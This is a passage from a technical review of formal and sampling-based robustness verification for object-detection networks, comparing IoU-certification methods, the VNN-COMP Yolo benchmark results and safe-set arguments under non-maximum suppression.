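The percentages cover only photographs whose unaltered version meets the tolerance, which leaves 97 photographs at α = 0.1. The random tests tried 100 altered images per photograph, so they give an upper limit on how many photographs could be proved robust. Brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 gave a similar pattern: 99.0% against 54.5% at α = 1, and 100% against 0% at α = 0.5.

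Joint checking still leaves some results "unknown". At α = 0.1, it proved 10 photographs robust, while 86 passed the random tests. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the computed set being too large, although random tests can also miss rare failures. When four objects overlapped the aeroplane, the joint method proved 51.6% of cases at α = 1, compared with 31.0% for the separate method, but it took about 231 seconds on average instead of 66.

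These figures probably overstate what a detector's verifier loses by treating score and IoU separately. The method that checks keypoints separately proves a stricter property than the one that matters. If a network violates the stricter property while its final result stays acceptable, no amount of splitting would help. IoUCert tests the property that matters and loses only the connection between score and IoU within each piece, so smaller pieces recover it. The two keypoint methods also compute their bounds differently, so checking the points together doesn't explain the whole gap.

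A joint check would also be harder to build for a detector. Luo and Liu describe the acceptable errors with linear inequalities, which their solver can handle directly, but the IoU test contains products.

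## What experiments with exhaustive verifiers found

The earliest experiments used networks that predict only one box. These networks have no candidate set, so a proof can fail only because the bounds on the box's position or class are too wide. Later experiments used detectors with dozens or hundreds of boxes but tested simpler kinds of image change.

### Networks that predict one box

Cohen and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks, each with four outputs for the edges of a box. One network finds a 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digit at a random position on a black 90 × 90 pixel image. The other finds the runway in 256 × 256 pixel images from LARD, a public dataset of runways seen from a landing aircraft. They tested each network on 40 images. The runway images all show Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away.

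For each image, they bounded the four edges with an existing tool, computed a range for the IoU, and counted the image as proved if the lower limit was at least 0.5. They never split an undecided problem. They compared two ways of bounding the IoU and three ways of bounding the network: interval arithmetic throughout, linear formulas throughout, and interval arithmetic for the inner layers with linear formulas for the output. The table gives the share of runway images proved under pixel-wise noise.

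| Bounds on the network | Bounds on the IoU | ε = 0.0004 | ε = 0.0006 | ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | Exact extremes | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |
| Linear formulas | Each operation separately | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Hybrid | Exact extremes | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid | Each operation separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Interval arithmetic | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Loose bounds at either stage are enough to make the proof fail. Even the best combination fails on most images at ε = 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, a smaller change than the file can record.

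How many images can be verified depends on the kind of change as well as its size. With the same network and the best combination of bounds, Cohen and colleagues proved 66.7% of the runway images robust to brightness changes of up to 0.008, ten times the previous limit.

The percentages for noise and brightness are consistent with a sample of 36 runway images, so four of the 40 may have failed before any alteration. The contrast results seem to come from a different sample, because one of the published figures is 69.1%, and no whole number of images out of 40 or fewer gives that percentage.

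Cohen and colleagues also followed one landing approach under brightness changes of up to 0.002. For one view their lower limit on the IoU was only 0.34, and they conclude that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a low lower limit doesn't show that any image fails, and their method doesn't search for a failing image. But there is good reason to expect lower IoUs at a distance, where the runway takes up fewer pixels. The runways in their images cover between 70 and 706 pixels, about the same areas as squares 8 and 27 pixels wide. If the predicted box is the right size but sits one pixel too far to the right and one pixel too low, the IoU is 0.62 for the small square and 0.86 for the large one. The same limits on the positions of the box's edges therefore guarantee a much lower IoU when the runway is small.

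### A complete verifier that proves less

Elboher and colleagues used nearly the same architecture but added outputs for the object's class. They tested networks for digits, runways and traffic signs, and ran their queries on α,β-CROWN, which searches for a failing image, then tries a quick proof and only then starts splitting. They compared this with the interval methods of Cohen and colleagues, allowing five minutes per query. Of those methods, the hybrid with exact IoU extremes did best.

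| Images | Method | Robust | Not robust | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hybrid with exact IoU extremes | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| Runways | Hybrid with exact IoU extremes | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 |

The paper's runway figures are inconsistent. Its text gives 434 cases solved by the new method, but its table lists 394 (135 robust and 259 not robust). With the 286 unknown cases, the new method's row totals 680, while every other runway row totals 720. The text's figure is 720 minus 286, so either the table omits 40 solved cases or its count of unknown cases is 40 too low. The new method solved 65% more runway cases than its best rival if the text is right, or 50% more if the table's solved count is right.

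α,β-CROWN's lead comes entirely from cases where the network fails. The interval methods found none of these because they never search for a failing image. The interval method proved robustness in more cases than α,β-CROWN on both datasets, even though it takes only about a hundredth of a second per case. Its advantage in proofs probably comes from using the exact extremes of the IoU, while α,β-CROWN has to approximate the products in the extra layers.

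Running both methods would settle at least 240 + 240 = 480 of the 680 digit cases, compared with 423 for the new method alone. The two counts can be added because no query can have both a valid counterexample and a sound proof.

Elboher and colleagues report an average time of 2.73 seconds for the digits. If the 257 cases with unknown results had each run for five minutes, they alone would have raised the average to at least 113 seconds, so either the average leaves them out or the tool stopped early on them.

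Some of the "not robust" verdicts may also reflect inaccuracy rather than a lack of robustness. In their main experiments, Elboher and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 perturbation sizes, and they don't mention removing images that the network already got wrong. Their runway network has a mean IoU of 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so it probably falls below the threshold on many unaltered images. A counterexample for such an image doesn't show that a small change can mislead the network, because the network was wrong before the change.

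The same problem affects the test of stricter thresholds. For traffic signs at ε = 0.0001, the number of proved images fell from 100 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Because the network's mean IoU is 0.732, many of the 45 images that were no longer proved at 0.7 may have had an IoU below 0.7 before any perturbation.

Still, 38% of the digit cases stayed unknown, even though each network predicts only one box and has fewer than two million parameters. The position of a box is therefore hard to verify even when the network predicts no other boxes. It remains unclear how much harder this is than verifying a class label. The digit and traffic-sign networks predict both from the same inner layers, so the two could be compared directly, but Elboher and colleagues publish results for the class only in combination with the position.

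Two other verifiers appeared in 2025. One, by Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza, propagates sets of images through a detector. The other, by Nirala and Sarkar, uses interval bounds without splitting to certify a YOLO runway detector. Brückner and colleagues count both among the methods that work only on toy models, though they were presenting a competing method.

### Detectors with many boxes

Brückner and colleagues tested IoUCert on four detectors that choose among many boxes. One is an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters that finds runways in images of 128 × 128 pixels. Two are YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million parameters each, which also find runways, at 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels. The fourth is the competition's small YOLOv2, trained on everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset.

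For each of the runway models, they drew 50 random test images that the model handled correctly, and for YOLOv2 they chose 50 images with a single object. They tested all four models against changes in brightness and contrast, and the YOLOv3 models against motion blur as well. Each query had a limit of 1,800 seconds on a computer with a current high-end graphics card. The table shows how many of the 50 images they proved robust to brightness changes, with the mean time for all 50 in brackets.

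| Model | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 48 (29 s) | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) | 0 (6 s) |
| YOLOv2 | 50 (4 s) | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) | 0 (1 s) |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | 50 (3 s) | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) | 28 (104 s) |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | 50 (10 s) | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) | 12 (304 s) |

All but three of the remaining queries in the table ended in "not robust". Those three, all for SSD at ε = 0.5, ran out of time. They are the only queries IoUCert left undecided out of 5,600 across all the published settings for these four models.

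By contrast, well over a third of the cases stayed unknown for the one-box networks. The main difference is probably the kind of change. Elboher and colleagues allowed every pixel to vary separately, while a change in brightness, in contrast or in blur at a fixed angle has one setting, so all the altered images lie along a single path. Brückner and colleagues publish no results for pixel-wise noise, so their ε of 0.1 is not comparable with the much smaller values in the earlier studies, and their results don't show whether anyone could verify the same detectors against such noise.

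For these simple changes, however, the verifier reached definite answers despite competition between boxes. YOLOv2 has 845 boxes and the smaller YOLOv3 model only 60, yet at ε = 0.1 their mean verification times were 24 and 20 seconds respectively, with no timeouts for either model. Splitting evidently resolved any disagreement between candidate boxes. The networks also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra boxes add no verification time.

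Each figure comes from only 50 images, so a result of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 66% and 90%. Some differences between models also have more than one explanation. The larger YOLOv3 model is far more accurate than the smaller one, but it was robust on fewer images at the largest brightness change, 12 against 28. Brückner and colleagues had to crop the images for the smaller model so that each runway was at least 10 pixels in size, so the two models may not have been tested on equally difficult images.

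The results for the largest values of ε need careful interpretation. Under contrast changes, the smaller YOLOv3 model was robust on 49 images at ε = 0.8 but on none at ε = 1.0, probably because the contrast can then fall to zero, leaving a blank image with no runway to find. For brightness, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the software capped them at white, as a camera does, a change of 1.0 would turn every image completely white. Since 28 images were still robust at that setting, the perturbation set probably includes values beyond white and black, in which case the proofs provide little evidence of robustness on overexposed photographs.

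The YOLOv3 models were most robust to blur. At the highest setting of horizontal motion blur, IoUCert proved the larger model robust on 49 of 50 images and the smaller one on 45.

### Few pieces, but slow ones

Verification takes longest at medium values of ε. For SSD under brightness changes, the mean time rises from 29 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 731 at ε = 0.1 and then falls to 6 at ε = 1.0. Small changes need little splitting, and large ones produce failures that the verifier finds almost at once. In between, many images are still robust, but proving it requires a long search.

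At ε = 0.1, SSD takes about 31 times as long to verify as YOLOv2, because it needs about three times as many pieces and each piece takes more than nine times as long. IoUCert examined 2,027 pieces for the 50 SSD images and 627 for the 50 YOLOv2 images. Dividing each detector's total time by its count gives about 18 seconds per piece for SSD and 1.9 seconds for YOLOv2.

At 18 seconds per piece, a limit of 1,800 seconds allows only about 100 pieces for each SSD image. By comparison, the classifier verifier of Xu and colleagues created almost 97,000 branches on average for its hardest problems. Verification of a detector this size can therefore time out after a very small search, even when the ambiguity between boxes isn't severe. An average SSD query at ε = 0.1 now needs about 40 pieces. If resolving the ambiguity tripled that number, the query would no longer finish in time.

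### What looser bounds cost

Brückner and colleagues made one change to the networks to help the verifier, replacing max pooling with average pooling in the SSD and YOLOv3 models. Max pooling, which detectors usually use to shrink their inner layers, replaces each small block of neighbouring values with the largest of them. An average is linear, so bound propagation handles it exactly, but a maximum needs an approximation. For example, if two values each lie between 0 and 1, any linear lower bound on their maximum is too low by 0.5 or more in at least one of the two cases where one value is 0 and the other is 1.

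To measure the effect, they trained a second YOLOv3 model for 64 × 64 images with max pooling. The two models are almost equally accurate. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, their mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, is 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. The results for brightness changes are very different:

| ε | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
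| 0.01 | 50 robust (3 s) | 50 robust (113 s) |
| 0.1 | 50 robust (20 s) | 41 robust, 9 timeouts (970 s) |
| 0.3 | 50 robust (56 s) | 15 robust, 2 not robust, 33 timeouts (1,602 s) |
| 0.5 | 47 robust, 3 not robust (90 s) | 5 not robust, 45 timeouts (1,620 s) |

At ε = 0.5, the verifier proved nothing about the max-pooling model. It timed out on 45 of the 50 images, and the published mean time understates the slowdown because it counts each timeout as only 1,800 seconds. The timeouts contribute 45 · 1,800 / 50 = 1,620 seconds to the mean, which is nearly all of it, so the five failing images took about four seconds each. Looser bounds barely affected the search for failing images, but they made proofs impossible within the time limit.

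The effect of max pooling depends on how the image is changed. With max pooling and contrast changes at ε = 0.5, IoUCert timed out on 49 images and proved none robust. Under horizontal blur at the same ε, it still proved 49 of the 50 images robust, but took an average of 637 seconds instead of 32.

This comparison is the clearest evidence that loose bounds lead to undecided queries, because both models have the same 60 boxes and the same tests to pass. But it doesn't separate the effect of wider limits on the scores, which add candidates, from that of wider limits on the offsets, which make each candidate harder to approve. Max pooling would also loosen the bounds on a classifier, so detectors share this problem with other networks.

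*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the network more thoroughly, rebuilding most of SSD from layers that limit how much the output can change when the input changes. In a network with Lipschitz constant L, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input, with both measured as straight-line distances. When trained on attacked images, the redesigned detector had a mean average precision on Pascal VOC under unfamiliar attacks up to 15 points higher than an ordinary SSD trained the same way.

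In principle, such a network could also help with the candidate problem. A known limit on how much each score can change would give the verifier a candidate set without bound propagation. But Lébé and colleagues leave the part that predicts the offsets unconstrained, so a box could still move anywhere. They test their detector with attacks and offer no proofs. They think guarantees are difficult for detectors because of IoU matching, NMS and the prediction of box positions, and that certified defences are still at an early stage.

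### Why tighter IoU limits saved so little

Brückner and colleagues also built the exact-extremes method of Cohen and colleagues into IoUCert and compared it with their own, which considers only boxes that the limits on centre and size allow. On the SSD model under brightness changes of up to 0.02, Brückner and colleagues' method gave IoU ranges that were more than 50% narrower on average, but this barely reduced splitting. The number of pieces fell from 378 to 370, and the mean time from 114.45 to 114.12 seconds.

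The other settings gave similar results. The tighter method usually needed 0 to 4% fewer pieces, and the largest saving was 14.3% (12 pieces out of 84). In one YOLOv2 setting, it needed three more pieces. Its mean time ranged from 4.8% longer to 5.4% shorter.

In earlier experiments by Cohen and colleagues, better IoU limits raised the share of runway images proved robust from 2.8% to 75.0%. But those experiments started from a much cruder baseline and did no splitting, so an image that failed at the first attempt stayed unproved. IoUCert can make up for wider limits by splitting a few more times.

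Brückner and colleagues explain the running times with a simple formula. Let n be the number of pieces that the older method examines and s the number that the tighter limits avoid. For each piece, bound propagation takes time c_prop, and the IoU limits take c_base with the older method or c_opt with the new one. Then

older method ≈ n · (c_base + c_prop)

new method ≈ (n − s) · (c_opt + c_prop)

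time saved ≈ s · (c_opt + c_prop) − n · (c_opt − c_base).

The tighter limits therefore save time only if

s/n > (c_opt − c_base) / (c_opt + c_prop).

Suppose computing the new limits adds 0.1 seconds per piece. Bound propagation takes 18 seconds per piece in SSD, so the new method would break even by avoiding 0.6% of the pieces. In YOLOv2, where propagation takes 1.9 seconds, the method would have to avoid about 5%. This fits the YOLOv2 results, where the new method was slightly slower in 10 of the 12 settings with ε up to 0.5.

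The formula fits SSD less well. The new method avoided 3.6% of the pieces at brightness limits of both 0.05 and 0.1, but it was 3.8% slower at 0.05 and 1.0% faster at 0.1. With fixed times per piece, the formula would give the same relative saving at both limits. Brückner and colleagues publish one mean time per setting and no repeated runs, so differences of a few per cent may be variation between runs. Either way, extra work on the IoU limits can't be the main reason for the small gain, because the method avoided too few pieces to save much time.

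A narrower IoU range often leaves the verdict unchanged. A range that shrinks from 0.30–0.90 to 0.45–0.75 is half as wide but still includes a threshold of 0.5. If both ranges lie above the threshold, the older method has already verified the box.

Brückner and colleagues recorded the IoU ranges of all boxes during verification, about 54,000 in total, although only the candidate boxes affect the verdict. If all these recordings come from the same run as the 370 pieces, that is roughly 145 boxes per piece.

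The paper reports that the tighter limits avoided over 95% of further exploration where the older IoU range was wider than 0.5, and less than 1% where it was narrower. The wide ranges make up 22% of those recorded, so if the percentages referred to whole pieces, the overall saving should be about a fifth, but it was only 2.1%. The percentages more likely count individual boxes, which would explain the small saving, because approving one box doesn't settle a piece in which another candidate still fails.

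Better IoU calculations may not help with such a candidate. If a box over the background might have the top score, its IoU with the runway is 0 under both methods, and the verifier has to keep splitting until it can rule the box out. Many such boxes would produce this pattern of much tighter IoU ranges but almost as many pieces. The pattern would also appear without any rival box if the limits on the offsets were so wide that even the correct box failed under both methods.

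Brückner and colleagues don't report the size of the candidate sets or how often an intermediate "unknown" came from disagreement between candidates, so their experiments can't separate these two causes. The data would be easy to collect, because IoUCert already computes the score and IoU limits for every piece. For each undecided piece, it could record the number of candidates and check whether the piece would have passed if the original top-scoring box were the only candidate. If so, the rival boxes caused the split.

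## What the shared competition benchmark tests

The success rates in the previous section aren't directly comparable, because researchers tested the verifiers on different networks, image changes and time limits. The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on the same networks and queries, using rented computers of equal cost. Its Yolo benchmark uses the same small YOLOv2 on which Brückner and colleagues ran IoUCert. But the property that the tools must verify doesn't involve ranking the boxes, and the benchmark's published description contains no test of their location.

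### A detector made small enough to verify

The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the team replaced YOLOv2's backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a much smaller network "for simplicity of verification". They kept the output format, so for a 52 × 52 pixel image the network still returns a block of 125 × 13 × 13 numbers, 25 for each of the 845 boxes.

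The proposers also trained the network on images altered to mislead it, and added a penalty on absolute values (an ℓ1 term) to the training objective. Both steps probably make the network easier to verify. The proposers argue that even a simplified YOLO has the features that distinguish detection from classification, namely many outputs, spatial reasoning about boxes and the need for reliable perception.

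The network's size is unclear. The competition's overview table lists between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs for the benchmark, but the benchmark contains only one network, which has 8,112 inputs. The table lists almost the same figures for a benchmark of database networks, so someone probably copied those into the wrong row.

### One good box is enough

An instance passes if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above a preset threshold. Write B for the set of boxes that the query covers, c for the object's class and τ for the threshold. The property is then

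for every x in X there is a box i in B with s_i(x) > τ and class of box i = c.

To compare this with the top-box property, let m_i be the lead of class c over the best other class within box i. As before, r_i is the lead of the best rival over box i, and q_i is the smallest amount by which box i passes its tests. Leaving ties aside, for every x in X,

benchmark: max over i in B of min(s_i − τ, m_i) > 0

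top box: min over i of max(r_i, q_i) > 0.

One good box is enough to prove the benchmark property because its formula takes a maximum over all boxes, whereas the top-box formula takes a minimum, so any bad box that might score highest prevents a proof. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a well-placed "dog" box scores 0.60, and a "cat" box over the background scores 0.90. The benchmark property holds because the dog box scores above the threshold, even though the top-box property fails because the highest-scoring box has the wrong class and location.

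If B contains every box and both properties use the same score threshold, the top-box property implies the benchmark property, because the top-scoring box is a good box. The benchmark property is therefore weaker, and a network can satisfy it on many images where its top-scoring box is wrong.

It is also easier to prove, because a verifier can pick one promising box and show that its score stays above τ and that class c stays ahead of the 19 other classes. These 20 separate claims are much like those for a classifier, and the verifier needs no candidate set.

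This shortcut can fail when different boxes detect the object on different images. Suppose a brightness change α runs from −0.1 to 0.1, box A scores 0.6 + 2α and box B scores 0.6 − 2α, both with the right class. Each score can fall to 0.4, so neither box stays above 0.5 throughout. But the scores always add up to 1.2, so at least one is always above 0.5. A verifier can prove this by splitting the range at α = 0, because A scores at least 0.6 on one half and B does on the other. The benchmark can therefore require a verifier to consider several boxes together, though never to decide which scores highest. The proposers' wording could also mean that one particular box must pass on every image, in which case this example would fail.

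The property applies to the network's raw output, before NMS, but a proof largely carries over to the filtered output. NMS deletes a box only when it keeps an overlapping box of the same class. Some box of class c therefore survives at or near the position of the box in the proof, as long as the detector's score threshold is no higher than τ.

### Whether location counts

The proposers' description specifies an object and a score but no IoU threshold. If the queries match that description, a verifier can ignore all 3,380 offsets in the output.

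Location may still matter indirectly, through the choice of boxes in B. Each cell is 4 pixels wide, and in YOLOv2 a box's centre can't leave its cell. If a query covers only boxes in the cell at the middle of the object, their centres stay within about 4 pixels of the object's centre in each direction. But if it covers all 845 boxes, a "dog" box in the opposite corner of the image counts as a detection.

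Even when the cell is well chosen, the benchmark property doesn't constrain the size of the box. For example, if a box exactly matches a 20 × 20 pixel object and a perturbation lowers both size offsets by 0.69, the box shrinks around the same centre to 10 × 10 pixels and its IoU falls from 1 to 0.25. The top-box property would fail at the usual threshold of 0.5, but the result for the benchmark property wouldn't change. The benchmark property therefore tests little of the spatial reasoning that the proposers give as a reason for the benchmark.

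### Which boxes a query can cover

Neither competition report lists the boxes in the queries, but the file format limits how many there can be. A query describes a counterexample as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of conditions that must all hold. In a counterexample to the benchmark property, every box in B has to fail. One box can fail in 20 ways: its score is too low, or any of 19 wrong classes scores higher than the right one. Two boxes therefore need 20² = 400 alternatives, three need 8,000, and all 845 would need a number of alternatives that is 1,100 digits long.

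A query written this way on the raw output therefore can't test every class for every box. It can cover only a few boxes, or it can test a single number per box, such as the score. Testing one number per box needs only one alternative, with up to 845 conditions. The top-box property has only the 17,745 alternatives counted earlier, but its IoU test isn't linear in the raw output.

Brückner and colleagues define correctness for the detector's final output. By that standard, a query about specific anchor boxes and one class tests only part of the detector. Proving such a query gives no information about the remaining boxes.

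### Results in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark had 72 instances in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams had voted to include in the main contest. It moved to the regular track in 2026. That year, the time limits for its instances totaled six hours, an average of 300 seconds each. The 2025 average can't have been longer, because the rules capped the total at six hours that year too. Brückner and colleagues allowed six times the 2026 average for each instance.

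Kaulen and colleagues give the results for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues those for 2026:

| Tool | 2025: proved | 2025: open | 2026: proved | 2026: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 1 | not listed | not listed |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 11 | 66 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 20 | 64 | 8 |
| Vibecheck | not listed | not listed | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 32 | 50 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | not listed | not listed | 8 | 64 |

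No tool refuted an instance in either year.

Most of these instances seem to need more than one round of bounds, even though no box has to outscore the others. SuperSimple, which was built as a basic comparison, looks for a counterexample and tries linear bound propagation, but never splits the problem into smaller cases. It proved 8 instances, while α,β-CROWN, which also splits, proved 66. The comparison isn't exact, because SuperSimple ran on a computer without a graphics card and may sometimes have run out of time.

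All three tools that took part in both years proved more instances in 2026. Better software is one likely reason. The instances may also have changed, because the organisers publish the final test sets only after teams have fixed their tools' settings. In a benchmark on aircraft maintenance, for example, α,β-CROWN refuted 23 of 62 instances in 2025 and 17 of 62 in 2026.

### Why the highest score of 2025 needs caution

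The lack of counterexamples makes false proofs hard to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool supplies one, every "robust" verdict counts as correct. A program that answered "robust" to all 72 instances without analysing the network would have received all 720 points in either year.

NNV led in 2025 with 71 proofs. Its developers describe several methods, including one based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues don't say which method NNV used on Yolo.

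The 2025 results on CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark with 200 instances, give a reason to doubt reported proofs. NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. The organisers penalised NNV for exactly 19 once they allowed a rounding tolerance of 0.000001 when checking counterexamples. On Yolo, no counterexample existed that could reveal a similar error.

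NNV is missing from the 2026 Yolo results, although its developers entered it for the whole regular track. The organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance, so NNV may have gone from 71 proofs in 2025 to none in 2026. The safest figure for 2025 is therefore the 61 proofs by α,β-CROWN, which received no penalties in that year's main contest.

The lack of counterexamples also doesn't show that the network is robust in general. The published description doesn't give the size of the perturbations or say whether the proposers left out images on which an attack could succeed. Brückner and colleagues found many images on which the same network violates the top-box property under large brightness changes.

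### Comparison with a classification benchmark

The CIFAR-100 benchmark is a natural comparison because the α,β-CROWN team also proposed it and the same tools ran on it in 2026. Its two networks sort images of 32 × 32 pixels into 100 classes.

| | Yolo | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 72 | 200 |
| Input values | 8,112 | 3,072 |
| Average time limit | 300 s | 100 s |
| α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / open | 66 / 0 / 6 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
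| Vibecheck: proved / refuted / open | 64 / 0 / 8 | 125 / 33 / 42 |
| NeuralSAT: proved / refuted / open | 64 / 0 / 8 | 104 / 33 / 63 |
| PyRAT: proved / refuted / open | 50 / 0 / 22 | 88 / 31 / 81 |

All four tools left a smaller share of instances unresolved for the detector than for the classifiers. For α,β-CROWN, the shares were 8% for the detector and 20% for the classifiers. On these figures alone, the detector was easier to verify, even though it has more than twice as many inputs.

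However, the CIFAR-100 instances were filtered more strictly than the Yolo ones. The CIFAR-100 proposers removed every image that basic linear bound propagation could already prove, so SuperSimple proved none of the 200. The description of Yolo mentions no such filter. Verifiers also had three times as long, on average, for each Yolo instance.

The networks and perturbations differ, and the reports don't give enough information to correct for the differences. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, but the size of the Yolo network is unknown because of the faulty table entry. Neither report gives the perturbation size for either benchmark, and a detector tested with tiny perturbations could easily look more robust than a classifier tested with larger ones.

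The properties also differ. A CIFAR-100 proof must establish all 99 margins, while a Yolo proof may need only 20 claims about whichever box is easiest to verify. Yolo's higher success rate therefore doesn't rule out that the top-box property is much harder to verify than classification.

The number of inputs alone can affect how hard a benchmark is to verify. The competition's cctsdb_yolo benchmark is also named after the YOLO family, but Ladner and colleagues list only two effective inputs for it. With two inputs, a verifier can split the input range directly, which is impractical with 8,112. In 2026, four tools settled all 39 of the benchmark's instances, proving 11 and refuting 28. The organisers have not yet published a description of the property being verified, so it is unclear whether the tools had to rank boxes or check their positions.

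The Yolo network could provide a fairer test of how much difficulty detection adds to verification. On the same images and with the same perturbations, a verifier could check the class within one fixed box, then the benchmark property over all boxes, and finally the top-box property. Since the network and the bounds would stay the same, any drop in the number of proofs would be due to the properties. Running the last check with and without the IoU test would also show how much of the difficulty comes from ranking boxes and how much from locating them.

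## What sampling can guarantee when several boxes compete

The competition's YOLOv2 is a reduced model because exhaustive verifiers can't yet handle the original. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a full-size YOLO model, which takes 640 × 640-pixel images. They make a statement about random images instead of proving one for every image, which lets them check the unmodified detector, including NMS.

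The property being verified is that the object does not disappear, which means at least one good box has to survive NMS. The guarantee is that, with 98% confidence, at least 98% of randomly altered images have this property. The confidence level means that at most 2% of possible samples would lead the verifier to a wrong conclusion. The proportion of images with the property depends on how the verifier draws them from the perturbation set. In the main experiments, every pixel value changes independently by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε.

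### What plain random testing proves

Suppose a detector loses the object on more than 2% of the altered images. Then a random altered image passes with a probability below 0.98, and 194 independently drawn images all pass with a probability below 0.98¹⁹⁴, which is just under 2%. So if 194 random images all pass, we can say with 98% confidence that the detector keeps the object on at least 98% of the altered images.

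On each image, the detector ranks its boxes, applies NMS and returns a definite list, so competition between boxes does not affect this argument. The tester needs no score bounds or candidate set, and 194 images are enough whether the detector has 60 boxes or 25,200.

Liu and colleagues use 37,000 samples per object for the same guarantee. They present this as a large saving because an established sampling theorem would need more than 11 million samples to bound the IoU of all 25,200 boxes together. But the property concerns one object, and the highest IoU among the boxes that survive NMS is a single number per image. The theorem as they state it needs only 854 samples to bound a single number.

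The extra samples therefore don't strengthen the formal guarantee. But they let the verifier analyse outputs that no sampled image produced, which could make its verdicts more reliable in practice than the guarantee requires.

### Three steps from samples to a verdict

1. Estimate the output ranges. The verifier runs the network on 30,000 random images and records the largest change in each output number. It then draws 5,000 new images and finds the smallest factor c by which it must multiply all these changes so that the ranges contain every new output too.
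2. Search the ranges for a violation. An optimisation solver looks for a combination of outputs within the ranges for which NMS might return no good box. If the verifier can rule this out, the verdict is "safe".
3. Test whether the network could produce the violation. If it seems out of reach, the verifier cuts it and its surroundings out of the ranges and repeats the second step.

Using a single factor c makes the first step practical. Although the network has over two million outputs, each new image contributes only one number, the factor that it would require. If more than 0.1% of all altered images required a factor above c, the probability that 5,000 random images included none of them would be below 0.7%. The first step therefore supports a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% that the paper assigns to it.

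The ranges treat every output as independent, so they also contain combinations that the network never produces. The third step tries to remove some of these. It can't simply measure the distance from the violation to the nearest sampled output, because with so many dimensions even an output that the network can produce usually lies far from every sample. Liu and colleagues correct for this with

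radius = max(0, (B − C · (A − B)) / (1 + 2C)),

where B and A are the distances from the violation to the nearest and farthest of 2,000 sampled outputs. To find C, the verifier takes 3,000 outputs that the network certainly produces, compares each with ten others, and records the largest ratio of the nearest distance to the gap between farthest and nearest.

If B = 10, A = 12 and C = 2, the verifier removes a ball around the violation with radius 1.2, much less than the observed distance of 10. If C = 5, the violation looks no more distant than a genuine output, the radius is 0, and the verifier removes nothing.

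In that case the algorithm returns "unsafe", although it hasn't found an image that produces the violation. It also returns "unsafe" when it reaches its limit on repetitions. This result corresponds to an exhaustive verifier's "unknown", not its "not robust".

Each repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a removed ball may contain a few real outputs. With one repetition, the paper's setting, both percentages are 98%. With ten, they would fall to about 89%.

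### The safe set

The second step needs a condition that rules out a disappearing object without simulating NMS on every combination of outputs. Liu and colleagues look for one dependable box. Box i belongs to the safe set if two conditions hold throughout the output ranges:

- Box i always has the right class, a score above the detector's threshold, and an IoU with the ground-truth box of at least τ.
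- Any box that could suppress box i also has an IoU with the ground-truth box of at least τ.

Another box could suppress box i if, for some outputs in the ranges, it has the right class, scores above the threshold and at least as high as box i, and overlaps box i by at least 0.45, the NMS threshold used here.

If the safe set contains at least one box, the object can't disappear for any outputs in the ranges. If NMS keeps a safe box i, the detector returns a good box. If NMS deletes box i, it must have kept another box of the same class that overlaps box i heavily and scores at least as high. By the second condition, that box is good too.

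This argument also covers chains, in which a third box suppresses the box that would have suppressed box i. NMS compares each box only with boxes that it has already kept, so a deleted box can't delete anything. In an invented example of this, all boxes have the same class and height and are 10 wide, the true box spans 0 to 10, and τ is 0.5.

| Box | Position | Score | IoU with true box |
|---|---|---|---|
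| A | 0 to 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 to 13 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| C | 6 to 16 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Box B overlaps both A and C with an IoU of 0.54, while A and C overlap with an IoU of only 0.25. NMS keeps C first and deletes B. It then keeps A, which overlaps C too little to be deleted. If C were missing, NMS would keep B and delete A. NMS returns a good box in both cases, as expected from the safe set, because only B can suppress A and B passes the IoU test.

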